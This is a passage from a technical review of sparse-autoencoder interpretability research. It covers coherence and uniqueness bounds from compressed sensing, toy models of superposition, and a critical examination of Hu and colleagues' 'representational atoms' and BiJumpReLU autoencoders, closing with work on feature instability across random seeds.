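Coherence describes pairs of units, but an activation vector is a sum of several. Rock, paper and scissors are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be, but they sum to zero, so an input with all three looks like an input with none. Hu and colleagues use results from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to extend the analysis from pairs to sums.

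Let $f$ be a list of unit values of which at most $K$ are nonzero. If all units have length 1, the squared length of the resulting activation vector is

$$\lVert Df \rVert^2 = \sum_i f_i^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} f_i f_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

For orthogonal units the second sum would be zero. In general, its size is at most $\mu \sum_{i \neq j} |f_i||f_j|$, and with only $K$ nonzero values this is at most $(K-1)\mu \lVert f \rVert^2$. Therefore

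$$\big(1-(K-1)\mu\big)\lVert f \rVert^2 \;\leq\; \lVert Df \rVert^2 \;\leq\; \big(1+(K-1)\mu\big)\lVert f \rVert^2$$

A dictionary has the restricted isometry property of order $K$ if it changes the squared length of every such list by a factor between $1-\delta_K$ and $1+\delta_K$, with $\delta_K$ below 1. Its units then behave almost as if they were orthogonal in sparse combinations. The inequality shows that $\delta_K$ is at most $(K-1)\mu$.

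Uniqueness takes one more step. Suppose two lists, $f$ and $g$, each have at most $K$ nonzero values and produce the same activation vector. Then $D(f-g) = 0$. The difference $f-g$ can have up to $2K$ nonzero values, so the inequality has to be applied with $2K$ in place of $K$:

$$0 = \lVert D(f-g) \rVert^2 \geq \big(1-(2K-1)\mu\big)\lVert f-g \rVert^2$$

If $\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$, the bracket is positive, so $f - g$ must be zero and the two lists are the same. Any combination of at most $K$ units is then unique.

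Hu and colleagues point out that the restricted isometry property of order $K$ is not enough to distinguish combinations of $K$ units. It ensures that no such combination produces zero, but two different combinations could still produce the same vector. Yang and de Hoog (2014) note in *New Coherence and RIP Analysis for Weak Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* that order $2K$ is sufficient.

The same condition guarantees that two practical algorithms will find the combination, according to a theorem in *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015). Basis pursuit finds the list of values that reproduces the activation vector with the smallest total absolute value. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the unit with the largest dot product with the activation vector, subtracts the part of the vector that the units picked so far can reproduce, and repeats the search on the remainder.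 Under this condition, it finishes in $K$ steps.

Hu and colleagues state the uniqueness theorem for their atomic inner product, but that version needs a correction. The proof requires units of length 1, and under the atomic inner product the units of an overcomplete dictionary are, on average, shorter. The pentagon is a counterexample. Its atomic inner products are 0.4 times its cosines, so the largest is 0.32, just below $\tfrac13$, and the theorem would imply uniqueness for $K = 2$. However, the two neighbours of any unit add up to 0.62 times that unit, so the same vector can be written as a multiple of one unit or as a sum of two others. With cosines, the largest value is 0.81, and the condition correctly guarantees uniqueness only for $K = 1$.

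### An example with 2,304 dimensions

The language model Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream, and one widely used set of sparse autoencoders for it has 16,384 units. For these numbers the Welch bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{16{,}384 - 2{,}304}{2{,}304 \times 16{,}383}} \approx 0.0193$$

The uniqueness condition is equivalent to $K < \tfrac12(1 + 1/\mu)$. The right-hand side is about 26.4 here, so the theorem would cover at most 26 active units even if a dictionary could reach the Welch bound exactly.

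A random dictionary does much worse. It has 134 million pairs of units, and although a typical cosine is 0.02, the largest is usually between 0.12 and 0.13. The theorem then covers only 4 active units. If even one pair of units is 60 degrees apart, the theorem covers only 1 active unit, however the other 16,382 are arranged.

The restricted isometry inequality also shows how much noise the combinations can tolerate. In the ideal dictionary, two different combinations of 13 units are at least 72% as far apart as they would be if all units were orthogonal. With 26 units, the guaranteed distance falls to 12% of the orthogonal distance, so noise could confuse two combinations even though they are still distinct.

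Raising the limit on active units takes many more dimensions because the Welch bound falls only with the square root of the number of dimensions. To cover 50 active units, a dictionary of 16,384 units would need more than 6,100 dimensions, even with an ideal arrangement.

### A sufficient condition, not a necessary one

A dictionary that fails the coherence condition may still keep its sparse combinations distinct. Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, compares coherence with the spark, the smallest number of units that are linearly dependent. Every combination of at most $K$ units is unique exactly when the spark is greater than $2K$. If the units are random, any 2,304 of them are almost certainly linearly independent, so the spark is 2,305. Combinations of up to 1,152 units are then unique, whereas the coherence condition guarantees uniqueness only for combinations of up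 to 4.

Computing the spark requires searching an enormous number of subsets, whereas computing coherence only requires comparing pairs. The spark also doesn't guarantee a minimum distance between different combinations, so two combinations of 1,000 units might differ by less than the noise.

*Improved Sparsity Thresholds Through Dictionary Splitting* (2009) explains that the coherence limit is so low because it has to hold for every dictionary with that coherence, including the worst. The four directions from a tetrahedron's centre to its corners are an example of the worst case. Their cosines are $-\tfrac13$, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only for $K = 1$. They also sum to zero, so the sum of any two is minus the sum of the other two. Uniqueness therefore fails at $K = 2$, and no condition based on coherence alone could give a higher limit for this coherence.

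That failure depends on negative values. If all values must be zero or positive, as in a sparse autoencoder with a ReLU, any combination of up to three corners of the tetrahedron is unique. The theorem allows both signs, so its limit can be stricter than necessary for nonnegative values, even in arrangements where it is tight for signed values.

Better results are available for typical inputs. *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* describes work by Joel Tropp in which the sparse signal is random instead of the worst possible one. One of the results bounds the chance that basis pursuit fails by

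$$2n\,e^{-1/(8\mu^2 K)}$$

If $\mu$ is near $1/\sqrt{m}$, this allows $K$ to grow roughly in proportion to $m/\log n$, while the worst-case condition limits it to about $\sqrt{m}/2$. This improves how the limit scales, but the accompanying conditions contain large constants, and in the 2,304-dimension example they permit fewer active units than the worst-case theorem does. Vompa takes a similar approach to reading by dot products. It fixes the set of active features independently of the random directions, which excludes the case where someone inspects the dictionary and picks the features that interfere most.

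### The price of a simple reader

Uniqueness means that the activations contain enough information to identify the active units, but a later layer must also be able to extract that information. Specifying which 26 of 16,384 units are active takes about 276 bits. If each dimension could take eight distinguishable values, 92 dimensions could hold them. The other dimension counts in this section are much larger because a particular kind of decoder must be able to read the units.

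A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation comes fairly close to this limit. A classical theorem of compressed sensing, which Garg and colleagues use as their point of comparison, states that basis pursuit can recover every combination of $K$ units exactly if the number of dimensions is of order

$$K \log(n/K)$$

In the example, this is about 168 times a constant, using natural logarithms. But basis pursuit optimises over all 16,384 values at once, whereas a neuron in the next layer computes only one dot product before its activation function.

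Garg and colleagues asked how many dimensions are needed if each feature has a fixed probe vector and every reading has to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, for all inputs with at most $K$ active features and values between $-1$ and 1. They found that a number of order $K^2 \log n$ is enough, and that at least on the order of

$$\frac{K^2}{\log K}\,\log\frac{n}{K}$$

is necessary. With a linear reader, doubling the number of active features therefore requires roughly four times as many dimensions, compared with about twice as many for basis pursuit. In both cases the number of features that can be stored still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

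The proof that $K^2 \log n$ dimensions are enough uses random directions, with each feature's direction serving as its own probe vector. Each active feature adds at most $\mu$ to the reading of another, so the total interference is at most $K\mu$. It stays within $\varepsilon$ if $\mu \leq \varepsilon/K$, and the formula for random directions gives the number of dimensions:

$$m \approx \frac{4K^2 \ln n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

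For 26 active features out of 16,384 and an error of 0.5, this is about 105,000 dimensions.

The lower bound is harder to prove. Nearly parallel representation vectors need not interfere, so it is not enough to show that some of them must overlap. Garg and colleagues work with the $n \times n$ matrix of all the numbers $v_i \cdot w_j$ instead. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, its other entries are the interference, and its rank is at most $m$. The proof then goes as follows:

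1. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon implies that if all the interference terms are smaller than $\varepsilon/K$, the rank must be large. If $m$ is too small for that, at least one pair of features interferes by more than $\varepsilon/K$.
2. The same theorem applies to any subset of the features. Every group of $n/(4K+1)$ features must therefore contain an interfering pair.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about how many connections a network of points must have, turns this into a count of interfering pairs. There are so many that at least one probe vector picks up $2K$ or more other features.
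4. At least $K$ of those features push the reading in the same direction. On an input where exactly these $K$ are active, the reading is off by more than $K \times \varepsilon/K = \varepsilon$.

The lower bound requires $n$ to be larger than $5K^3/\varepsilon^2$. For 26 active features and an error of 0.5, this threshold is about 350,000 features, so the bound does not apply to the dictionary of 16,384.

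### What a cut-off can and cannot do

Neurons in a neural network also have a bias and an activation function. Garg and colleagues show that the same lower bound holds, up to a constant factor, when each reading only has to exceed a threshold if its feature is present and be at or below it otherwise.

If each probe vector is scaled so that its own feature alone produces a reading of 1, the cut-off must lie between 0 and 1. With too few dimensions, there is some probe vector for which $K$ other features each produce a reading slightly larger than $1/K$ in magnitude, all with the same sign. If the sign is positive, those $K$ features together produce a reading above 1 when the probe's own feature is absent. If it is negative, they can cancel that feature when it is present. Neither a bias nor a ReLU can correct these errors, because a bias only moves the cut-off and a ReLU never reverses the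 order of two readings.

On typical inputs, however, a cut-off helps a lot. Suppose the 16,384 directions are random and 26 randomly chosen features are active, each with the value 1. The interference in each reading then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}/48$, or about 0.11. A cut-off of 0.5 classifies all 16,384 features correctly on about 49 out of 50 inputs. With 50 active features, about six absent features per input exceed the cut-off, and with 100, more than 130 do.

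These results are consistent with the theorem. Someone who knew the dictionary could raise any absent feature's reading to about 1.75 by choosing an input that contains the 26 features that interfere with it most. A random input almost never contains such a set.

Without the cut-off, the average error is large however rare the features are. Shi and colleagues prove that if features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best linear reader leaves at least a fraction $(n-m)/n$ of that variance unexplained. In the example this is 86%. The same formula covers the two features with opposite directions, where a linear reading accounted for only half of their variance. With the cut-off, less than 0.1% of the variance is left unexplained for the random dictionary with 26 active features.

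An error that is small compared with 1 can be large compared with the variance of a feature that is almost always zero. Anyone who claims that a layer can "read" its features therefore needs to specify whether the error is small on every input or only on average, a distinction made by Hänni and colleagues.

### What small networks learn

The theorems show which arrangements would work, and experiments on small networks show what training actually finds. Elhage and colleagues explain their toy model as a balance between two terms. For a version without a ReLU, the loss is roughly

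$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first term falls as the network represents more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In this version it never pays to store more features than there are dimensions.

If only one feature is active and its direction has a negative dot product with another feature's, the ReLU sets the other feature's reading to zero, so the overlap causes no error. A negative bias can also remove small positive readings, but it shrinks the values of features that are present. Training therefore favours directions more than 90 degrees apart, as in opposite pairs and triangles.

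The simplest case has two features and one dimension. The network can drop one feature or give the two features opposite directions. Shi and colleagues compare the expected squared error of these options when each feature is independently present with probability $p$. If the network drops a feature and always reads it as 0, the expected error is $p$. Opposite directions cause an error only when both features are present, for an expected total of $2p^2$, so they are better if $p$ is below $\tfrac12$. If the network instead reads the dropped feature as its average value, the expected error from dropping it is $p(1-p)$, and opposite directions are better only if $p$ is below $\tfrac13$.

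Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this kind while varying how often the features occurred and how important the second one was. The networks changed abruptly from one solution to another, and the boundaries resembled those they calculated by comparing the candidate solutions' losses. They call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath pointed out that a version without a bias can also give both features the same direction when both are important and frequent, even if they are uncorrelated.

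In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per stored feature stayed near 1 and then near $\tfrac12$ over wide ranges as features became rarer, instead of falling smoothly. The plateau at $\tfrac12$ came from pairs of features stored in opposite directions along a single dimension.

### How much of a dimension each feature gets

The plateaus describe averages. For individual features, Elhage and colleagues calculated the feature dimensionality $D_i$, the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. Shi and colleagues show that it is identical to a measure that other researchers call feature capacity. It equals 1 if a feature is orthogonal to all others, and the total over all features cannot exceed the number of dimensions. In the trained networks, the values clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a shape:

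| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Many of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves when they repel one another. Larger arrangements often split into orthogonal groups. For example, five features in three dimensions could each have a capacity of $\tfrac35$, but the networks instead formed a triangle and, at right angles to it, a pair of features pointing in opposite directions. Features in different groups don't interfere, so each feature has only a few others that can disturb it, and several are less likely to do so at once.

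The shapes change when some features are rarer than others. In one experiment with five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues made one feature rarer than the rest. The other four moved towards it, making the pentagon lopsided. When the feature was about 2.5 times as rare as the others, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs. Correlations between features also change the arrangement.

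Elhage and colleagues thought these shapes might partly be a peculiarity of their model, and wrote that it was "very unclear" what would carry over to real networks. Shi and colleagues review another toy model, with a quadratic loss, in which features tend to share one large block of dimensions instead of forming small polygons. There, sharing can help only if the features' values are more prone to extremes than a normal distribution, as measured by the average fourth power. For yes-or-no features, this means being present on fewer than about 21% of inputs. In both models, sharing depends on features being rare, but the exact threshold and the geometry depend on the loss.

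The toy networks also had an easier task than a language model, because they only had to store and recover artificial features whose frequency and importance the researchers had chosen. A language model must also compute with its features, and nobody has a list of them to calculate capacities for. Researchers can calculate capacities for the directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, but the average for 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions cannot exceed about 0.14, whether or not the network uses any of them. Capacity also doesn't measure how well a feature can be read. The triangle has the highest total capacity possible in a plane, even though its three features can cancel out.

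## Measuring the distinguishability of neurons and learned features

Sparse combinations of overlapping units can be unique in theory, but researchers have to measure whether a trained network's units meet the conditions. Hu and colleagues have tried to measure this in two papers. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, posted in September 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers three language models. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, from November 2026, extends the method to a wider range of networks, including image generators.

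Both papers score units on how well they rebuild activations and on how distinguishable they are. Neurons score very low on distinguishability, publicly available learned features score higher, and units from the researchers' own sparse autoencoders score close to the maximum. However, the distinguishability score depends heavily on how many units are active at once, and even a nearly perfect score does not guarantee that combinations of units are unique.

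### Representational atoms

Hu and colleagues call a set of units representational atoms if it has three properties:

- **Representability:** every activation vector is a weighted sum of units, $h = Df$.
- **Sparsity:** each sum uses at most $K$ units.
- **Separability:** the atomic inner product of any two different units is at most $\epsilon$ in absolute value.

The definition doesn't fix $K$ or $\epsilon$, but the coherence condition from the previous section, $\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$, connects them, because it guarantees that no two combinations of at most $K$ units produce the same vector. Hu and colleagues call this uniqueness monorepresentationality.

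The definition allows $K$ to be as large as the number of dimensions. Any $m$ linearly independent directions in an $m$-dimensional layer therefore satisfy it, even random ones, because the atomic inner product makes them orthogonal. Only a small $K$ distinguishes interesting atoms from an arbitrary set of axes.

### Fidelity and stability

The score for rebuilding activations is called fidelity. It is the share of the variation in the activations that the units account for:

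$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat h_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat h_i$ is the reconstruction of the activation vector $h_i$, and $\bar h$ is the average activation vector. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

The score for distinguishability is called stability. A large dictionary usually contains a few pairs of units that overlap a lot, and a few inputs may activate unusually many units. Hu and colleagues therefore apply the coherence condition to quantiles instead of to the extremes. For a share $q$ between 0 and 1, $K_q$ is the number of active units that a share $q$ of inputs do not exceed, and $\mu_q$ is the overlap that a share $q$ of pairs do not exceed. Stability is the largest share at which the condition holds:

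$$q^* = \sup\left\{ q \;\middle|\; \mu_q < \frac{1}{2K_q - 1} \right\}$$

For example, suppose 99% of inputs activate at most 10 units. The condition then requires an overlap below $1/19$, or about 0.053. If 99% of pairs overlap by less than that, stability is at least 99%.

*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* uses "stable" differently, to describe features that sparse autoencoders keep recovering as their dictionaries grow. A high $q^*$ doesn't imply this kind of stability, because two autoencoders could both score 99% with entirely different units.

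### What a high stability score allows

The uniqueness theorem requires the condition to hold at $q = 1$, meaning for the largest overlap and the largest number of active units. Even when the score is slightly below 1, many pairs can violate the condition. One of Hu and colleagues' dictionaries has about 221,000 units and therefore 24 billion pairs. They report an average stability of 99.78% for dictionaries of this size on one model, which allows 54 million pairs to violate the condition. The average unit would belong to nearly 490 of those pairs.

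Uniqueness can fail completely even when stability is high. If every unit in this dictionary had an exact duplicate, only one pair in about 221,000 would consist of duplicates, so stability could still be 99.9995%. Yet no activation vector would have a unique decomposition, because one could replace any active unit with its duplicate.

The abstract of *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* therefore overstates the result in saying that more than 99.8% of atoms satisfy the uniqueness condition. The score is a share of pairs and of inputs rather than of atoms, and in the duplicate example no atom would be distinguishable from all the others. A low score is also inconclusive, because the coherence condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary.

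### Why neurons score so low

*Towards Atoms* tested neurons on about 20,000 names of people, places and things, across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The neurons had a fidelity of 100% but an average stability of only 0.5%. The low stability is puzzling if neurons are the coordinate axes of activation space, as the main text of the November paper describes them. The dictionary would then be the identity matrix, which has zero coherence, so stability would be 100%.

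The November paper repeats the comparison, and its Methods section explains the discrepancy. Hu and colleagues use the neurons inside each MLP, the part of a transformer layer that applies a nonlinear function to individual neurons. They represent each neuron by its outgoing weights, which form the direction it adds to the MLP's output. Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 such neurons per layer but only 2,304 output dimensions, so these directions form an overcomplete dictionary and cannot all be orthogonal. Fidelity is perfect by construction because the MLP's output is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

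A score as low as 0.5% mostly reflects how many neurons have nonzero activations. Neurons in these models almost never output exactly zero, and if all 9,216 count as active, the condition requires an overlap below $1/18{,}431$, or about 0.00005. Even among random directions, only 0.2% to 1% of pairs would meet that requirement, depending on whether the units are rescaled to equal length. The low score therefore gives little evidence about whether the neurons' directions are unusually hard to tell apart. Ignoring negligible activations would raise the score.

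### An autoencoder with two thresholds

To find units that score well on both measures, Hu and colleagues designed a sparse autoencoder called BiJumpReLU. Its encoder takes a dot product for each unit, then sets the reading to zero unless it lies outside two learned thresholds, one negative and one positive:

$$\sigma(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \tau_- \leq x \leq \tau_+ \\ x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

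The earlier JumpReLU design, which *Towards Atoms* used, has only the positive threshold. Hu and colleagues added a negative threshold because a direction and its opposite lie on the same line, so which one is called positive is arbitrary. *AbsTopK* (2025) makes the related argument that an autoencoder limited to positive values has to split a concept with two poles, such as male and female, into two features.

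A drawback of allowing both signs is that a single unit could represent two unrelated features, one for each sign. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues often stored pairs of unrelated features in opposite directions. Merging such a pair into one unit would also raise stability slightly, because it would remove the overlap between the two opposite units, which is the largest possible.

Hu and colleagues prove that thresholds can identify the active units if the overlaps are small enough. The argument is easiest to follow when all $K$ active units have positive values, between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, and all units have length 1:

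1. The reading of an inactive unit consists only of interference, which is at most $\mu K f_{\max}$.
2. The reading of an active unit is its own value plus interference from the other $K-1$, so it is at least $f_{\min} - \mu(K-1)f_{\max}$.
3. A threshold fits between these two numbers if

$$f_{\min} > \mu\,(2K-1)\,f_{\max}$$

With 20 equal activations, the coherence has to be below $1/39$, or about 0.026. If the largest activation is five times the smallest, the limit drops to $1/195$, or about 0.005. A dictionary of 221,000 units in 2,304 dimensions cannot meet this lower limit, because its coherence is at least 0.0207 by the Welch bound. With a fivefold range of activations, the theorem covers at most 5 active units in such a dictionary, even if its coherence is as low as the bound allows.

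The theorem also assumes that the dictionary is known. It shows that suitable encoder weights exist, but not that training will find the dictionary. In *Towards Atoms*, encoders and decoders that started from separate random values moved towards the relationship in the theorem during training, which is some evidence that training finds such weights.

### Two gaps in the proof

The thresholds remove only the readings of inactive units. The readings of active units still contain interference, so the autoencoder's output may not equal the original activation vector exactly, although Hu and colleagues state that it does. With 20 activations equal to 1 and a coherence just below $1/39$, a reading could be wrong by up to $19/39$, almost half the true value. *Towards Atoms* argues that these errors are zero on average, but individual errors can still be nonzero. The proof does show which units are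 active and whether their values are positive or negative. Another step, such as a least-squares fit using only the active units, could then recover the values.

The other gap also affects the uniqueness theorem, because the proof assumes units of length 1. Under the atomic inner product, their average squared length is $m/n$, or $1/96$ for 221,000 units in 2,304 dimensions. If a single unit of that squared length is active with a value of 1, the theorem's encoder gives a reading of $1/96$, and the output is $1/96$ of the original vector. Dividing each encoder row by its unit's squared length fixes this, and a trained encoder can learn that scaling.

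Stability scores could have the same problem. If all units in this dictionary had equal length and were not rescaled, no inner product between them could exceed $1/96$, even for exact duplicates. Any such dictionary would then meet the condition for up to 48 active units. A formula in an appendix to *Towards Atoms* divides the inner products between atoms by the atoms' lengths. The November paper divides by length when it compares whole activation vectors, but not when it defines coherence between units.

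Its results suggest that the experiments did rescale the units. A TopK autoencoder keeps the $K$ largest readings on every input, so the number of active units is constant. With $K = 50$, stability is therefore the share of pairs whose overlap is below $1/99$. Without rescaling, nearly all pairs of random directions would meet this condition. With rescaling, about 37% would for Gemma-2-2B and 46% for Gemma-2-9B, close to the 39% and 49% that Hu and colleagues report for text from Wikipedia.

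### Five types of autoencoder

The main experiment compares five types of sparse autoencoder on eight combinations of model and dataset:

- text from Wikipedia, with Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3.5-9B;
- names from the database Wikidata, with both Gemma models and Olmo-Hybrid-7B;
- captioned images from LAION-COCO, with the image generators Stable Diffusion v1.5 and FLUX.2-klein-9B.

For each language model, Hu and colleagues chose six layers and trained a separate autoencoder of each type on each layer. For the image generators, they used three stages of generation in one model and six combinations of layer and stage in the other. The language-model dictionaries had between 215,000 and 223,000 units. The table gives the lowest and highest average across the eight combinations.

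| Autoencoder | Readings it keeps | Fidelity (%) | Stability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | all positive ones | 64–87 | 73–89 |
| TopK | the 50 largest | 81–92 | 30–54 |
| AbsTopK | the 50 largest in magnitude | 80–92 | 29–54 |
| JumpReLU | those above a learned threshold | 75–95 | 64–98 |
| BiJumpReLU | those outside two learned thresholds | 86–97 | 98–99.8 |

BiJumpReLU had the highest average on both measures in all eight combinations. Its stability was slightly higher than JumpReLU's for Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia (99.8% against 98.4%) and much higher for FLUX (98% against 64%).

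The TopK autoencoders scored low because they had 50 active units, and random directions would have scored about the same with that many. When Hu and colleagues reduced $K$ to 20 for Gemma-2-2B, stability rose from 39% to 85%, while fidelity fell from 89% to 80%. By the same calculation, random directions would score above 99.8% if nearly all inputs activated at most 8 units. *Towards Atoms* reports 8 to 10 active units for its own autoencoders. Differences in stability may therefore depend mostly on how many units are active, and only slightly on how training arranged them. BiJumpReLU's achievement is reconstructing the activations well with so few active units.

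Hu and colleagues say that ReLU cannot identify atoms because it has no threshold, but they define their ReLU autoencoder without a bias, which puts it at a disadvantage. The autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues has a learned bias, which works as a threshold when it is negative.

### Comparison with public autoencoders

Hu and colleagues also tested Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma models. On Wikipedia text, the versions with 16,384 units had 72% fidelity and 68% stability for Gemma-2-2B, and 66% fidelity and 92% stability for Gemma-2-9B. Larger versions had fidelity 3 to 5 percentage points higher and slightly lower stability. In the earlier test on names, features from Gemma Scope and its counterpart for Llama averaged 49% fidelity and 68% stability, compared with 99.9% and 99.85% for the atoms.

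The public autoencoders were at a disadvantage in the test on names because they were trained on continuous text to work with any input, whereas the atoms came from autoencoders trained on the names themselves. *Towards Atoms* says the comparison is not meant to show that its autoencoders are better. It also calls the features' stability score an ideal upper bound, because the uniqueness theorem assumes perfect reconstruction.

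Memorisation is a more serious concern. Each language-model autoencoder in the main experiment had over 210,000 units but was trained on only 300,000 activation vectors. In the test on names, the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries had more than 36,000 units for 20,000 names. An autoencoder with at least as many units as training examples could store each example as its own unit. Its fidelity would then be perfect, and because only one unit would be active per input, its stability would also be perfect as long as no two units were parallel. Such a dictionary would provide no information about how the network composes its representations.

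The trained autoencoders did not go that far, since they used several units per input and many units responded to more than one name. But *Towards Atoms* found that fidelity was high only when the dictionary exceeded a critical size that depended on the amount of training data. The paper attributes this to larger datasets containing more atoms. Partial memorisation would produce the same pattern. Testing the dictionaries on held-out activations would help distinguish these explanations, but neither paper describes such a test.

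### From unique decomposition to a single meaning

Hu and colleagues argue that a unit can have a single meaning only if its combinations are unique. Suppose the same activation vector equals the sum of a "French" unit and a "cooking" unit, and also equals a "dog" unit alone. The activations then don't determine whether the text is about dogs. An encoder would still output one of the two decompositions, perhaps consistently, but the encoder would determine which one, not the activations.

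Unique decompositions don't ensure that each unit has only one meaning. For example, the rotated code for French and dogs has unique decompositions but includes a polysemantic neuron.

The same happens with atoms. In layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, where *Towards Atoms* reports a fidelity of 99.84% and a stability of 99.78%, six atoms respond to "Beijing". One responds only to Beijing and Shanghai. Another also responds to the Finnish municipality of Siikainen, the film *36 China Town* and the software executive Jim Allchin. Some atoms in later layers are more coherent. One in layer 4 responds to Beijing and seven other Chinese cities, but another in the same layer responds to Beijing and Cadbury.

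To test the relationship more broadly, Hu and colleagues drew 10 random units from each autoencoder and up to 10 inputs that activated each unit. A language model, or a person for images, then looked for the largest group of these inputs that shared a reasonably specific meaning. People also checked the language model's judgements. The monosemanticity score is the share of inputs in that group, so a unit with 7 related inputs out of 10 scores 0.7.

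Across the 40 combinations of model, dataset and autoencoder type, stability and monosemanticity had a rank correlation of 0.71. The correlation was also positive within each of the eight model-dataset pairs, ranging from 0.37 to 0.93.

These correlations do not show that distinguishability makes units monosemantic. The 40 points come from the same five types of autoencoder, which differ in more than their stability. Sparsity could also raise both scores, since a unit that is active on fewer inputs has fewer chances to respond to something unrelated. A unit that only one input activates automatically scores 1. One example unit from FLUX responded mainly to several patches of the same region in a single image, which counts as coherent but is weak evidence of a general concept.

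### Atoms and human concepts

The comparison with HowNet tests whether atoms match sememes, the basic components of meaning that experts have identified. Hu and colleagues used 2,135 sememes, such as "district", "morning" and "bacteria", each with a list of the HowNet entries it applies to. They trained new BiJumpReLU autoencoders on every layer of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using about 123,000 English entries. They compared the sememes' lists with lists of the entries that activate each atom, using the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the atom's entries that belong to the sememe) and recall (the share of the sememe's entries that activate the atom).

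Only about 1% of sememes matched a single atom. In Gemma-2-2B, the best single atom for a sememe had an average precision of 0.69 but a recall of only 0.23, so it typically covered a small part of the concept. The researchers then combined atoms from all layers, repeatedly adding whichever one improved the F1 score most. The combinations averaged 62 atoms. They raised recall to 0.99 without changing precision, which increased the average F1 score from 0.31 to 0.81. The other two models gave similar results.

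Some combinations are small and convincing. Two atoms in Gemma-2-2B cover all eight entries for "Malawi" and add only "Kwacha", the country's currency, which the experts arguably left out by mistake. But the combination for "bacteria" uses 109 atoms and includes 49 entries that HowNet doesn't list under that sememe, such as "announcer", "free port" and "state funeral". The researchers judged that only 5 of the 49 clearly belonged.

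Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer-grained than human concepts and combine to form them. The finding that single atoms rarely match sememes is well supported, but the success of the combinations is harder to interpret. For Gemma-2-2B, the search could use as many as 800 atoms for one sememe, chosen from up to 3.8 million across 26 layers, to cover lists taken from 123,000 entries. With that much choice, it might also cover lists that have no common meaning. The researchers found that combinations spread over more layers did not score higher, but this doesn't show how well the search would do on arbitrary lists. They could test that by shuffling the entries among the sememes and repeating the search. These autoencoders also had more units than there were entries (147,000 for Gemma-2-2B), so memorisation could have produced some of the narrow atoms in the combinations.

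## Whether a network has one correct set of units

More than one dictionary can have perfectly distinguishable units for the same activation vectors. The coherence condition guarantees unique sparse decompositions only within a given dictionary. Neither it nor Hu and colleagues' stability score rules out a second dictionary that decomposes the same vectors, just as uniquely, into different units. In the coloured-shapes network, for example, every activation vector has exactly one sparse decomposition into the six colour and shape directions and exactly one into the nine combinations.

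Researchers test whether a network's activations favour one dictionary over all others by training several sparse autoencoders on the same network and comparing the dictionaries they learn. Agreement would be evidence for a single correct set of units, but disagreement is harder to interpret because it could result from flaws in the autoencoders.

### Autoencoders that differ only in their random seed

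Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose then paired every feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

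Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. These features were harder to interpret on average, but many had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a list of the features the network uses. They attribute the differences between dictionaries to the training loss, which has many local optima. But such a loss could produce different dictionaries even if the network had a single correct one.

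Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often the same features reappeared. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. On average, a feature from one autoencoder had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in about 75% of the others. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they had a match in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

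The unstable features contributed little to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions. Removing them did much less damage than removing stable features, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their lower frequency. Unstable features also responded more often to details of spelling. Automatically generated explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of them, compared with 11% of stable features.

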